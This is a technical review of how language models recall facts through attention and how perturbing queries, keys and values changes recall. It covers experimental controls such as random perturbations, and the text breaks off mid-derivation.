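# Sensitivity of factual recall in language models to perturbations of internal attention representations

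## How language models recall facts and what attention does

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers train it by adjusting its weights, often billions of numbers, until it predicts a very large body of text well. In the process, the weights come to store a lot of information about the world. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", even a fairly small model will usually continue with "Paris", although the prompt does not contain the answer. Researchers call this factual recall.

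Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its characteristic part is attention, a calculation that carries information from one word of the text to another using three kinds of vector (lists of numbers), called queries, keys and values. If recall depends on these vectors, then swapping, erasing or otherwise altering them should damage it. Many experiments have tested how much damage this does and of what kind. Most use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with up to about 20 billion parameters, and some use models with 70 billion. It is not yet known how far the results apply to larger commercial systems.

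### From prompt to prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "The capital of France is" would typically give five, one per word. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table, and this vector then passes through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that appears often in this research, has 48 of them. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

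$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention layer and $m_i^{\ell}$ the output of the feed-forward layer. Each layer reads the running total and adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

The feed-forward layer, which many papers call an "MLP" (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers think of the layer as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies the associated content. They also refer to the "keys" and "values" of this memory, which are different from the keys and values of attention.

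After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final token, "is", by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In a decoder-only transformer, the type behind most chatbots, a token's state can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The answer therefore has to appear at "is", and whatever the model computes at "France" affects the answer only if it reaches "is".

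Because the final state is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit of "Paris" splits into contributions from each part of the model. The split is approximate in practice because a normalisation step rescales the total first. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this technique, which is called direct logit attribution. Several of the findings below use it.

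### Queries, keys and values

Attention is the only operation in the model that lets one token affect another, a point that *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) makes in describing the architecture. It runs in several parallel units called attention heads. Each head computes three vectors from a token's state:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

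The head then compares the query of the current token $i$ with the keys of all tokens $j$ up to and including $i$, and uses the result to average their values:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and the $W$ matrices are weights that the model learned in training.

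At "is", the query and key projections determine which tokens an attention head reads from. The query projection $W_Q$ turns the state of "is" into a query vector, and the key projection $W_K$ turns the state of each token that "is" can attend to into a key vector. When the query and a token's key point in similar directions, their dot product is large and that token gets a large attention weight $A_{ij}$. The value projection $W_V$ determines what each token contributes to the weighted average. The output projection $W_O$ maps this average back to the width of the residual stream, and the head writes the result by adding it to the stream.

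Suppose, for illustration, that after division by $\sqrt{d}$, "France" scores 3 and each of the other four tokens scores 0. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^0$ is 1, "France" receives 20.1/24.1 of the attention, or 83%, and the others receive about 4% each. The weights always add up to one. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of the query and key are independent with variance 1, the dot product has variance $d$. They suspected that very large scores would push the softmax into a range where training barely progresses.

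The original transformer used eight heads of 64 dimensions each. Each head has its own projections and therefore its own attention pattern, and the attention layer's output is the sum over heads. In the literature, "head output" can mean either the weighted average of values or the vector that results after applying $W_O$, and researchers intervene on one or the other depending on the experiment.

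Many newer models have fewer key and value heads than query heads. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed grouped-query attention, which divides the query heads into groups and gives each group one key head and one value head. They tested it on T5 XXL, a model with a separate encoder and decoder, after a short period of extra training. With eight groups, the average score over seven datasets was 47.1, against 47.2 with a full set of key and value heads, and the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds. *HydraHead* (2026) describes the scheme as the predominant choice in modern models. Grouping matters for experiments that perturb one head at a time, because in a model with 32 query heads and eight groups, changing one key head affects four query heads.

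The formula above also barely depends on word order. The most common remedy, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), is rotary position encoding. The model groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair $\ell$, counting from zero, turns by $b^{-2\ell/d}$ radians per position, where $b$ is a fixed base, so the first pair turns one radian per token and later pairs turn more slowly. Position then affects the score between a query and a key only through the difference between their positions, as *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) shows. Some models rotate only part of each vector and compare the rest on content alone. The rotation does not change a vector's length, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026)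 notes, and the model does not rotate the values.

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The program stores these vectors in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that this cache can become the main demand on memory in long texts. This gives engineers a practical reason to delete or round off keys and values. The cache does not need to hold past queries. A lasting error in a cached key or value can therefore affect every later token, whereas an error in one query directly affects only the token that produced it.

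### The account of recall from 2022 and 2023

How does "Paris" get to the final position? The best-known answer comes from two studies of GPT-style models.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to study factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They first ran the model normally on a prompt that calls for a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Then they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which tended to stop the model from giving the right answer. In further runs they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its clean value, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the state of the last subject token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. When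 they restored the feed-forward and attention contributions separately at that token, the feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers then copies the information to the last token.

Geva and colleagues examined the second half of this account more closely. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), each on about 1,200 prompts that the model had answered correctly. Their main method, attention knockout, sets the attention weights between chosen positions to zero over a window of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J). Stopping the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking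 its attention to the remaining words, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The relation's effect peaked in earlier layers than the subject's regardless of which the prompt named first.

From this and further tests they derived an account in three steps, which for the capital of France would run roughly as follows.

1. The early feed-forward layers enrich the state of "France" with many associated attributes. To measure this, Geva and colleagues converted the state of the last subject token into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and counted how many of the top 50 occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at that token reduced it by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.
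2. Information about the relation, here "capital of", reaches the last token.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers read the enriched state of "France" from the last token and write "Paris" there. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the token that an attention layer's update promoted most was the model's eventual answer in at least one layer. For feed-forward layers the figure was 31.3%.

The third step involves more than copying. When attention promoted the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so the head picked it from many candidates. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's value and output matrices alone linked the subject to the attribute. Some factual knowledge therefore seems to be stored in the attention weights, which would make values a sensitive place to intervene.

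These results call for caution because both experiments cover only facts that the model gets right, and converting inner states into vocabulary tokens is only approximate, especially in early layers. The comparison in step 1 zeroes the same number of feed-forward and attention layers but does not control for the size of the outputs removed. If the early feed-forward outputs are larger, some of the gap between 88% and 30% could reflect the size of the disturbance more than the importance of the component.

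Recall can also depend on several heads at once, rather than on a single head that retrieves the answer. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) analysed the predictions of Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on a small hand-written set of facts. Some heads attend mainly to the subject and promote things connected with it. In a prompt about Germany's capital, these would include BMW and the Rhine as well as Berlin. Other heads attend mainly to the relation and promote capitals in general, such as London and Rome, largely regardless of the country. Mixed heads do both, and feed-forward layers also promote answers of the right type. Berlin ranks first because all these components promote it. Subject heads promote their associations even when the prompt asks for something else. For example, a head that links Michael Jordan to basketball still promotes "basketball"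 when the prompt asks for his country. If recall is a sum of this kind, removing one contribution will often lower the answer's score without changing which answer ranks first.

Later work found that model families differ in how they recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall than the feed-forward layers do.

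### Two ways of answering and two kinds of hallucination

Everything so far concerns parametric recall, in which the model answers from its weights. In context reading, the model takes the answer from the prompt. For example, a prompt might contain a page from a novel in which the French government has moved to Lyon, then ask where the capital is in the novel. The right answer is "Lyon", and an attention head could copy that word from the page to the last position without using anything the feed-forward layers store about France. Perturbing attention may well affect the two abilities differently, so a test that mixes them will be hard to interpret.

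The distinction also applies to errors. "Hallucination" usually means a fluent statement without support, and there are two kinds. A factuality hallucination is false about the world, such as "The capital of France is Rome." A faithfulness hallucination is unsupported by the text that the model is supposed to use. In the example of the novel, "Paris" would be a faithfulness hallucination even though it is true.

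In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) linked attention to factual errors in Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using more than 40,000 prompts. They measured the size of the vectors that attention carries to the last position from the tokens that constrain the answer, such as the name in a question about a basketball player's year of birth. The models tended to answer correctly when these vectors were larger. A simple classifier trained on these attention patterns predicted errors about as well as the model's own confidence did. This is only a correlation, however. The attention weights also predict how well known the player is, and models do better on well-known players anyway. A model may attend strongly to a name because it has a lot of information there to collect, in which case forcing more attention onto an obscure name would not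 help much.

### Test sets and measures

Four datasets come up repeatedly. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test edits to a model's knowledge. Each of its 21,919 records has a true fact, a false alternative, and prompts that rephrase the fact or concern neighbouring subjects. TriviaQA pairs quiz questions with documents that may contain the answers, so researchers can use it to study parametric recall or context reading. PopQA contains short questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. TruthfulQA has questions that many people would answer falsely, for example because of a popular misconception.

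The simplest score is exact-match accuracy, the share of questions for which the output matches a reference answer, usually ignoring differences in capitalization and punctuation. It can count a correct answer as wrong if the wording differs from the reference, and it doesn't detect a perturbation's effect unless the answer changes.

Logit difference is more sensitive. It is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, say "Paris" minus "Rome". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 2 makes "Paris" about 7.4 times as likely as "Rome". The measure detects a disturbance that shrinks this difference even if "Paris" still ranks first. The result depends on which wrong answer is chosen. Chughtai and colleagues criticise the measure for hiding part of the task, since anything that raises the logits of all capitals equally cancels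 out in the subtraction.

For longer answers, many studies use ROUGE-L recall. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the output and the reference, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference. If the reference is "Paris", the output "It is certainly not Paris" gets the maximum score of 1. Ainslie and colleagues used another ROUGE metric to evaluate summaries and call it a flawed evaluation.

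Other measures assess fluency, or whether the output is still well-formed language. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text. Researchers can compute it on ordinary text to measure how much general damage a disturbance does, or use an undisturbed model to compute it on the disturbed model's output. The second method can give misleadingly good scores to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Researchers can detect this with a repetition rate, the share of words or short phrases that have already occurred in the output. MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human-written ones and approaches 1 as the two distributions become more similar. It can't be used to evaluate a single answer, and it doesn't measure whether the texts are true.

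Meng and colleagues used a measure related to the repetition rate. It is an entropy score over two- and three-word sequences that falls when text becomes repetitive. Their comparison of methods for rewriting facts shows why such a score is needed, because an edit can succeed and still make the model's text repetitive. One version of a method called Knowledge Editor made the new fact more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, but its entropy score was 383, against 627 for the unedited model. Another version produced a passage about Pierre Curie that ended up repeating the word "medicine" over and over. The score does not fully capture fluency, since human judges found text from one editing method somewhat less fluent than text from another, though the two had almost identical entropy scores.

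In experiments on attention, the more common danger is that low accuracy hides a fact the model still stores. Suppose a researcher perturbs the keys in every layer, and the model continues "The capital of France is" with "the the the the the the". Exact match gives this zero, the same score as "Rome, on the banks of the Tiber". But the perturbation has not changed the weights, and the logits for the first word might be 14 for "the", 11 for "Paris" and 7 for "Rome", which would still make "Paris" about 55 times as likely as "Rome". Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this failure from the loss of the fact. A
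 repetition rate would provide a clue, since five of the six words repeat an earlier one.

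## What a change to a query, key or value does to the calculation

The attention formula alone predicts much of what changing a query, key or value should do. For one head at the final token, "is", in "The capital of France is", the score given to token $j$ is $s_j = q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights $a_j$, and the head's output before the output projection is $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$.

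### Changing a value

Suppose a researcher replaces the value $v_j$ with another vector $v'_j$ and leaves the queries and keys alone. The weights stay as they were, so the head output changes by exactly

$$\Delta o = a_j\,(v'_j - v_j)$$

This holds however large the replacement is. *ReasonCache* (2025) derives the result and also shows that if several values each move by less than some distance, the head output moves by less than that distance too, because the weights add up to one. The output projection is also linear, so what the head adds to the residual stream changes in proportion.

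In the earlier example, "is" gives 83% of its attention to "France", so 83% of a change to the value of "France" reaches "is". A token with 1% of the attention would pass on 1% of a change to its value. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) finds that the same factor applies when training adjusts a value, so the head output moves more at a position that gives that value more attention.

A new value can also bring in content that no token in the prompt supplied. If $v'_j$ comes from a prompt about Italy, the head attends to position $j$ as strongly as before, but the content it collects there is about Italy.

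### Changing a key or a query

A change $\delta k_j$ to one key alters that token's score by $q \cdot \delta k_j/\sqrt{d}$. Only the part of the change that lies along the query counts, so a random direction usually does much less than an aligned one of the same length. A change $\delta q$ to the query alters every score at once, each by $\delta q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$. In both cases the softmax turns the changed scores into changed weights. For small changes, differentiating it gives

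$$\delta a_j \approx a_j\Big(\delta s_j - \sum_l a_l\,\delta s_l\Big)$$

which is the form in *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026). The sum is the average change in score, weighted by attention. Subtracting it keeps the total of the weights at one, and it also means that raising all scores equally has no effect.

When only one score changes, the formula reduces to $\delta a_j \approx a_j(1-a_j)\,\delta s_j$. The factor $a_j(1-a_j)$ is 0.25 for a token with half the attention and about 0.01 for a token with 99% of it. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token is called saturated, and small changes in keys or queries barely change its attention weights.

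The effect on the head output follows by combining the changed weights with the values:

$$\delta o \approx \sum_j a_j\,\delta s_j\,(v_j - o)$$

An error in a key therefore has little effect if the token receives little attention, or if its value is close to what the head already outputs. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* reaches a similar result for the rounding errors from storing keys with fewer bits. It finds that the expected squared error from one entry of a key is proportional to the squared attention weight, the squared distance between the token's contribution and the head's output, and the square of the matching query entry. An error in a key entry thus also has little effect when the matching query entry is close to zero.

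The distance term explains why a head can attend less to a token and still produce the same output. If a prompt names France twice and both mentions carry similar values, weakening one mention's key shifts attention to the other, so the output barely changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair. It proves that the model's sensitivity to an attention score can be close to zero even when its sensitivity to the attention weight is large. A researcher who measures only the effect of a small key change could wrongly conclude that the head doesn't use the token.

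Changing a key or query changes only the attention weights. Because these weights are never negative and always add up to one, the head output remains a weighted average of the values already present. Such a change therefore cannot make this head promote "Rome" more than the single value that promotes it most, whereas a change to a value can.

### Large changes and long prompts

The first-order formulas are unreliable for large edits. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that when only one key varies, that token's attention weight is a sigmoid function of its score, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If a token has 99% of the attention and its score falls by 6, the linear formula gives a new weight of about 93%, but the exact calculation gives 20%.

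Researchers often use linear estimates to search a model for important components, so the error in these estimates matters in practice. Kramár and colleagues found that the estimates missed many important keys and queries in the language model Pythia-12B. They avoided many of these misses by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the network.

Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, describe the same threshold. A saturated head is stable until a disturbance gives another token the highest score. Attention then jumps to that token, a change they call circuit collapse. Changing only the query's length cannot cause this, because it multiplies every score by the same positive factor and preserves their order.

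Menary and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer trained to add numbers, by randomly changing the lengths of its queries and keys. Noise of about 11% made 1% of the saturated attention patterns collapse. In two variants of the model, the same effect took noise of 7.5% and 5.5%. Yet noise of only 1% on queries, keys and values in all layers lowered accuracy by 10% or more. When they restricted the noise to queries and keys, heads with spread-out attention accounted for most of the drop in accuracy at low noise levels. This fits the theory, but they acknowledge that such heads may simply be more common or more important in this model. We also can't infer much from an addition model about where the threshold lies in a language model.

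Prompt length also affects how much an edit changes attention. Suppose the token that holds the answer scores 8 and all others score 0. With ten other tokens, it gets 99.7% of the attention, and still gets 97.6% if an edit lowers its score by 2. With 10,000 others, the same edit cuts its share from 23% to 4%. The same error in a key should therefore do far more harm when a model has to find one detail in a long document than when it completes a short factual prompt. A study that compares context reading with parametric recall needs to account for prompt length.

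Comparing key edits with value edits of equal size raises a further problem. *FAD-KV* (2026) proves an upper limit on the damage from errors in both:

$$\|\Delta o\| \le \frac{2\,\hat{V}\,Q\,E_k}{\sqrt{d}} + E_v$$

Here $E_k$ and $E_v$ are the largest errors in any key and any value, $Q$ bounds the length of the query, and $\hat{V}$ bounds the lengths of the altered values. A value error enters the limit directly, while the contribution of a key error scales with $Q$ and $\hat{V}$. The distance moved is therefore not a useful measure for comparing the strength of a key perturbation with that of a value perturbation.

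### Zeroing a key and masking a token

Setting a token's key to zero does not stop a head from attending to that token, because a zero key gives a score of 0, to which the softmax still assigns a nonzero weight. Masking sets the score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight exactly 0. *AtMan* (2023) draws this distinction in discussing how to suppress tokens.

Zeroing a key sets its score to 0, so the size of the effect depends on what the score was before. Many heads have an attention sink, usually the first token in the prompt, which receives much of the attention regardless of its content. Suppose the sink has a score of 3, the subject 1 and one other token −1. The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 2.72 and 0.37, and dividing each by their total, 23.17, gives the attention weights in the first row of the table.

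| Edit | Weight of sink | Weight of subject | Weight of other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Zero the subject's key | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Zero the other token's key | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Zero the sink's key | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| Zero the query | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Mask the subject | 0.982 | 0 | 0.018 |

Zeroing the subject's key lowers the subject's weight by more than half, but only to 0.047. Zeroing the other token's key raises that token's weight from 0.016 to 0.042, because its score goes up from −1 to 0. Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, zeroed the keys of keywords in selected heads and described this as equivalent to no word attending to them. But in this example both tokens still receive attention after their keys are zeroed. If the paper's edits zeroed a key with a negative score, attention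 to that keyword would have increased.

Zeroing the sink's key causes the largest change in the table, multiplying the subject's weight by more than five. A random selection of tokens is therefore not a neutral comparison if it includes the sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes methods that use this effect deliberately to reduce hallucination. They shift attention from sinks to selected tokens, such as the image tokens in models that process pictures.

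Zeroing the query also raises the subject's weight in this example, from 0.117 to 0.333, because every token then scores 0 and the head averages their values equally. Zeroing the subject's value leaves all the weights in the first row unchanged and removes all of the subject's content from the head's output. Masking the subject would remove the same content, but would also redistribute its weight to the other tokens.

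Researchers sometimes zero only one entry of a key. This removes one term from the score, the product of that entry and the corresponding query entry, divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The term can be positive or negative, so researchers must compute it to know whether the score will fall or rise.

### Where in the calculation the edit takes place

Two programs that "zero the key" can produce different results. One reason is the bias, a constant vector that some models add after a projection, so that $k_j = x_j W_K + b_K$. Ferrando and colleagues note that Llama, PaLM and OLMo models leave biases out of attention. Without rotary encoding, a key bias adds the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels it. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) both conclude that the key bias is redundant.

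The key bias is no longer redundant when a researcher zeroes keys. If the bias adds 2 to every score in the example, the scores become 5, 3 and 1, and the weights stay the same. If the researcher then zeroes the subject's key before the model adds the bias, the subject's score becomes 2 and its weight 0.047, as in the table. Zeroing the key after the bias gives a score of 0 and a weight of 0.007. If the bias instead subtracts 2 from every score, zeroing the key after the bias raises the subject's weight from 0.117 to 0.265. The bias has no effect on the intact model, but it can determine whether zeroing the key lowers or raises the subject's weight.

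A value bias adds the same constant to the head output whatever the attention pattern, because the attention weights sum to one. Zeroing a token's value after the bias is added also removes that token's share of the constant.

With rotary encoding, the result of some edits depends on whether they are made before or after the rotation. Zeroing a whole key has the same result either way, because rotating a zero vector gives a zero vector. Swapping keys between two prompts also has the same result either way if both tokens are at the same position. If they are not, a key copied after the rotation still encodes its old position. The rotation mixes paired entries, so a single entry zeroed before the rotation generally becomes nonzero afterwards, and zeroing it after the rotation deletes a different mixture at each position. Zeroing both entries in a pair avoids this. If the model has a key bias,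 the bias is rotated too, and its effect on the scores no longer cancels exactly.

Grouped-query attention makes the effect of zeroing a key still harder to predict. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* lists 28 query heads and four key-value heads per layer for Qwen-2.5-7B, so each key serves seven queries. Because these queries differ, the same zeroed key may lose attention in some heads and gain it in others. Dinh and colleagues edited fewer heads in grouped models, one in Llama 3.1-8b compared with two in Llama 2-7b. But each key head in Llama 3.1-8b serves four query heads, so the single edit still affected more query heads than the two edits in Llama 2-7b.

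Later layers also rescale what the head writes. Modern models normalise the residual stream before every attention and feed-forward layer, either with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean and standardises the spread, or with RMSNorm, which only rescales. After RMSNorm, a small change matters only to the extent that it alters the direction of the state, and it matters less the longer the state is. A large change also alters the scale of everything already in the state. For example, adding a vector at right angles to the state and half as long makes the state about 12% longer, so rescaling shrinks the original content by about 11%. Menary and colleagues argue that heads can interfere with one another in this way, because the shared rescaling changes the lengths of later queries, keys and values even when they depend on unrelated information. Some models normalise queries and keys again after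 projecting them, which removes any change in length the researcher makes before that step but not one made after it.

### Editing the prompt or every generated token

The model generates text in two phases. During prefill, it processes the prompt and fills the key-value cache, and during decoding, it produces the new tokens. A prompt-only edit applies during prefill, and a continuous edit applies in both phases.

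For a one-token answer, such as "Paris", editing only the prompt has the same effect as continuing the edit during generation, because the model computes the first new token from the last position of the prompt. The two methods affect later tokens differently. After a prompt-only edit, altered keys and values normally stay in the cache, where new tokens attend to them with unaltered queries. An altered query is not cached, but higher layers compute their keys and values from the states it affected, and these are cached. If the program alters only the prefill calculation and caches the original vectors, new tokens attend to original keys and values in the edited layer and altered ones in the layers above it.

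Dinh and colleagues swapped keys and values only in the prompt and scored the first word of the answer, so the swap was fully in effect for at least the start of that word. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, also altered queries and keys only during prefill, on the grounds that continuing into decoding would damage the model's basic ability to produce language. This restriction is sensible for isolating how a model processes its prompt, but it also protects fluency, so fluent output after such an edit is weak evidence that the edited entries are unimportant for fluency.

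Mistakes can accumulate under a continuous edit. If each new token had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 87% of 100-token answers would contain at least one error. Real errors are not independent; for example, a repeated word makes further repetition more likely. A long answer under a continuous edit may therefore collapse even if the same edit barely affects the first token.

### What each edit should do to the answer

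The algebra so far covers a head's output, but the rest of the network determines how that output affects the answer. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the error in linear estimates of the effect of replacing an activation, in models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They trace most of the error to non-linear processing after the edited component. For feed-forward neurons, the curvature of the whole network exceeded that of the neuron itself by a factor of 2 to 66, with almost no correlation between the two. Kramár and colleagues, however, improved their estimates considerably by correcting the softmax locally. The results are compatible because a saturated softmax is an unusually sharp non-linearity, and only queries and keys pass directly into it. Estimates for queries and keys therefore have to account for both the softmax and the later layers.

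The predictions below assume that the edited head matters for the fact. The last column is the least certain because it also relies on Chughtai and colleagues' finding that other heads and feed-forward layers promote answers of the right type. When the subject's contribution disappears, these components should still favour some capital city. Edits across many layers could make the model repeat itself whichever vector they target, because they also disturb heads that handle grammar.

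| Target | Direct effect | What should fail first | How the failure should look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query of the last token | Moves attention among all tokens, at this position only | Finding the right token, especially in a long prompt | A wrong answer of the right type, or a detail copied from the wrong part of the prompt |
| Key of the subject | Changes how much later tokens read from the subject, without adding new content | Access to the subject, first in heads with spread-out attention | A less confident or generic answer, such as a better-known capital |
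| Value of the subject | Changes the content in proportion to attention, with the same attention pattern in that layer | The content of the answer | After a swap, a fluent and specific answer about the other subject; after zeroing, a generic one |
| Head output | Changes everything the head contributes at one position | The head's share of the answer's logit | A smaller logit difference, often with the same answer still first if other heads supply it |

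## Random perturbations as controls

Almost any large enough edit to a language model lowers its accuracy. Suppose a researcher erases the keys of "France" and the model stops answering "Paris". Those keys may have been necessary for recalling the fact, or the edit may have been so large that the model could no longer complete any sentence properly. To find out which, the researcher can make a random edit of the same size. If the model stops answering "Paris" after that edit too, the first result is no evidence that the keys of "France" had a special role.

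*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) gives an example from hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with linear layers that need less compute. Removing the linear layers reduced mean accuracy over five benchmarks to 0.202. Removing the same number of components at random reduced it to 0.199, so the drop depended little on which components were removed. The two figures may also be close because neither model could still do the tasks. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with five options gives an accuracy of 0.2.

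Once a model is only guessing, accuracy can't show further damage. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes this problem in GPT-2 small, which scored 0.0% on an arithmetic task, so no edit could lower its accuracy. A comparison with random edits needs a measure that can still change, such as logit difference.

The effect of a random perturbation also depends on where it is applied. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared selected heads with random ones in models of about a billion parameters. In an OLMo model, removing five selected heads concentrated in the first layer cut performance on one task by 80.5 percentage points, but removing random sets of five heads, matched to the same part of the model, also cut it by 57.5 points on average. The paper concludes that the first layer does critical processing of the input and that losing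 any five of its heads is destructive. In a Pythia model, where the selected heads for another task were spread over layers 4 to 11, removing five random heads from those layers had almost no effect.

### What to randomise and what to match

Researchers can randomise several parts of an experiment, and each choice tests a different alternative explanation.

| Random element | Question the control answers | What to match |
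|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Would editing any other words do the same? | Number, position, word frequency, attention received, and whether the set includes the attention sink |
| Heads | Would any other heads do? | Number, layer, size of output, attention to the same tokens |
| Dimensions (single entries of a vector) | Would any other entries do? | Number, layer, typical size of the entries |
| Directions | Would any push of this strength do? | Length, or disruption of unrelated text |
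| Donor prompts | Would activations from any other prompt do? | Language, sentence structure, position of the replaced token |
| Labels | Would the search find something equally effective in meaningless data? | The examples and the whole search procedure |

Matching the number of edited parts is the easiest step and often the least adequate. Suppose a key has a length of 12 and one of its 128 entries is 10. Zeroing that entry removes 69% of the key's squared length, whereas zeroing an entry of 0.5 removes less than 0.2%. Both edits zero one dimension, but the first removes 400 times as much squared length.

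*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) dealt with this in a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Zhou selected feed-forward neurons that seemed to respond to frightening scenes. One control used the same number of random neurons, and another also matched the number in each layer. A third replaced each neuron, where possible, with one from the same layer whose average activation was within 10% of the original's. For a fourth control, Zhou shuffled the images' emotion labels and repeated the whole selection. This tests the search procedure, because a search through many thousands of neurons will always return some that look selective, even when the labels are meaningless.

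Controls for attention heads need similar care. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a set of name-copying heads in a 160-million-parameter model. It built 200 control sets from heads in the same layers that also attended to names and wrote strongly at the final position. On one measure, replacing the selected heads had an effect of 0.319, compared with 0.316 for the best control set. On a second measure, the selected heads scored 0.240 and at least one control set scored 0.250. A control that ignored what the heads attend to would probably have made the selected set look much more exceptional.

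A more closely matched control does not always give a harder test. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared selected sets of 100 heads in an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model with two kinds of random set. One kind matched only the layer of each head, and the other also matched the attention the head received. One selected set had a larger effect than all 20 attention-matched sets, but not larger than all 20 layer-matched sets. Researchers cannot know in advance which property of a head explains its effect, so reporting results for more than one kind of match is safer.

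With donor prompts, the choice of control also determines what the experiment measures. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" change only the landmark, while those from an Italian translation of the original prompt change the language but keep the landmark. A random donor from a large body of text changes the landmark, language, grammar and topic together, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the fact. When testing recall of the capital of France, a prompt about another country's capital is therefore a better donor than a random sentence, although the random sentence is still useful for measuring how much harm an arbitrary replacement does.

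Heimersheim and Nanda also note that zero has no special meaning for most activations, and they consider the average activation over a dataset a slightly more principled replacement. The choice made little difference in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), which removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B most important for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with averages. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

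### Why a random direction is a weak comparison

Many experiments add a vector to a hidden state, query, key or value, and compare the effect with that of adding a random vector of the same length. Geometry makes this comparison easy to pass.

Let $w$ be a vector of length 1 in the direction that matters. For an edit to a key, this is the direction of the query that reads it. Let $u$ be a random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. We can choose the axes so that $w$ lies along the first one, and then $u \cdot w$ is simply the first entry of $u$. The squares of all $d$ entries add up to 1, and a random direction favours no axis, so each square averages $1/d$:

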